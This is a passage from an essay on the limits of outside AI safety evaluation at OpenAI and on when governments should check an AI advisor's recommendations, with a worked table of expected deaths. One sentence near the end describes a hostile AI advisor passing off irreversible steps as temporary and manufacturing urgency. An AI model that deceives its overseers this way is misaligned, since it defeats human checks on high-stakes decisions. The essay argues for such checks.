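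Critics say these terms break OpenAI's promise, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that Apollo may speak freely only to employees the company has approved. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The terms are better than June's, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

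Even with excellent access, evaluators can only challenge an AI model. The company decides whether to act on their findings, and only the company can change the model. Evaluation is also unreliable. Researchers told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often fail to predict how a system will behave outside the test.

Evaluators may also need AI to do their work. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). He noticed these problems because he could still judge the work, but a less expert investigator might have accepted the agents' advice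 about whether AI agents were safe.

### When there is no time to argue

The main objection to letting people challenge or overrule AI advisors is that it takes time and lets them reject sound advice. People who know less than an AI system often make its decisions worse when they overrule it, and an epidemic keeps spreading while a committee reviews the advice. Some challenges cause little delay because specialists can review a decision while others carry it out, but sometimes a government has to choose between acting now and checking first.

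Suppose an AI advisor tells a government that somebody has released an engineered virus in the capital. It recommends sealing off the city at once and releasing a live vaccine that spreads from person to person. The government thinks each recommendation has a 95 per cent chance of being sound. Its scientists can check either one in a day. They would catch 90 per cent of bad recommendations but would also wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound ones.

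If sealing the city is the right decision, waiting a day leads to 30,000 deaths and never sealing it leads to 200,000. If it is a mistake, sealing the city kills 1,000 people who can't reach a hospital. If the vaccine is safe and necessary, waiting a day leads to 20,000 deaths and never releasing it leads to 500,000. If it is dangerous, releasing it kills ten million people, and nobody can recall it. This table shows how many more people die on average under each policy than if the right choice were made immediately.

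| | Sealing the city | Releasing the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice at once | 50 | 500,000 |
| Check for a day, then do what the scientists say | 45,000 | 115,000 |
| Reject the advice | 190,000 | 475,000 |

The objection holds for the city but not for the vaccine. In the city, insisting on a check first would lead to almost 45,000 more deaths on average, and the government can reopen the roads if the scientists find a mistake. For the vaccine, the check saves about 385,000 lives on average, even though it delays a sound recommendation and sometimes stops one. Checking the vaccine advice would still be better if the government were 99 per cent sure of it.

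A government could therefore decide in advance which kinds of action it will take on an advisor's recommendation alone and which must wait for a check, depending mainly on whether it can undo them. People should sort these actions themselves, because a hostile advisor would have reason to describe irreversible steps as temporary and to make every decision look urgent.

How well the check works depends on the skill of the people who carry it out. If the scientists were so out of practice that they caught only half of the bad recommendations and rejected 30 per cent of the sound ones, checking the vaccine would lead to about 406,000 deaths on average, only slightly fewer than rejecting the advice without looking at it.
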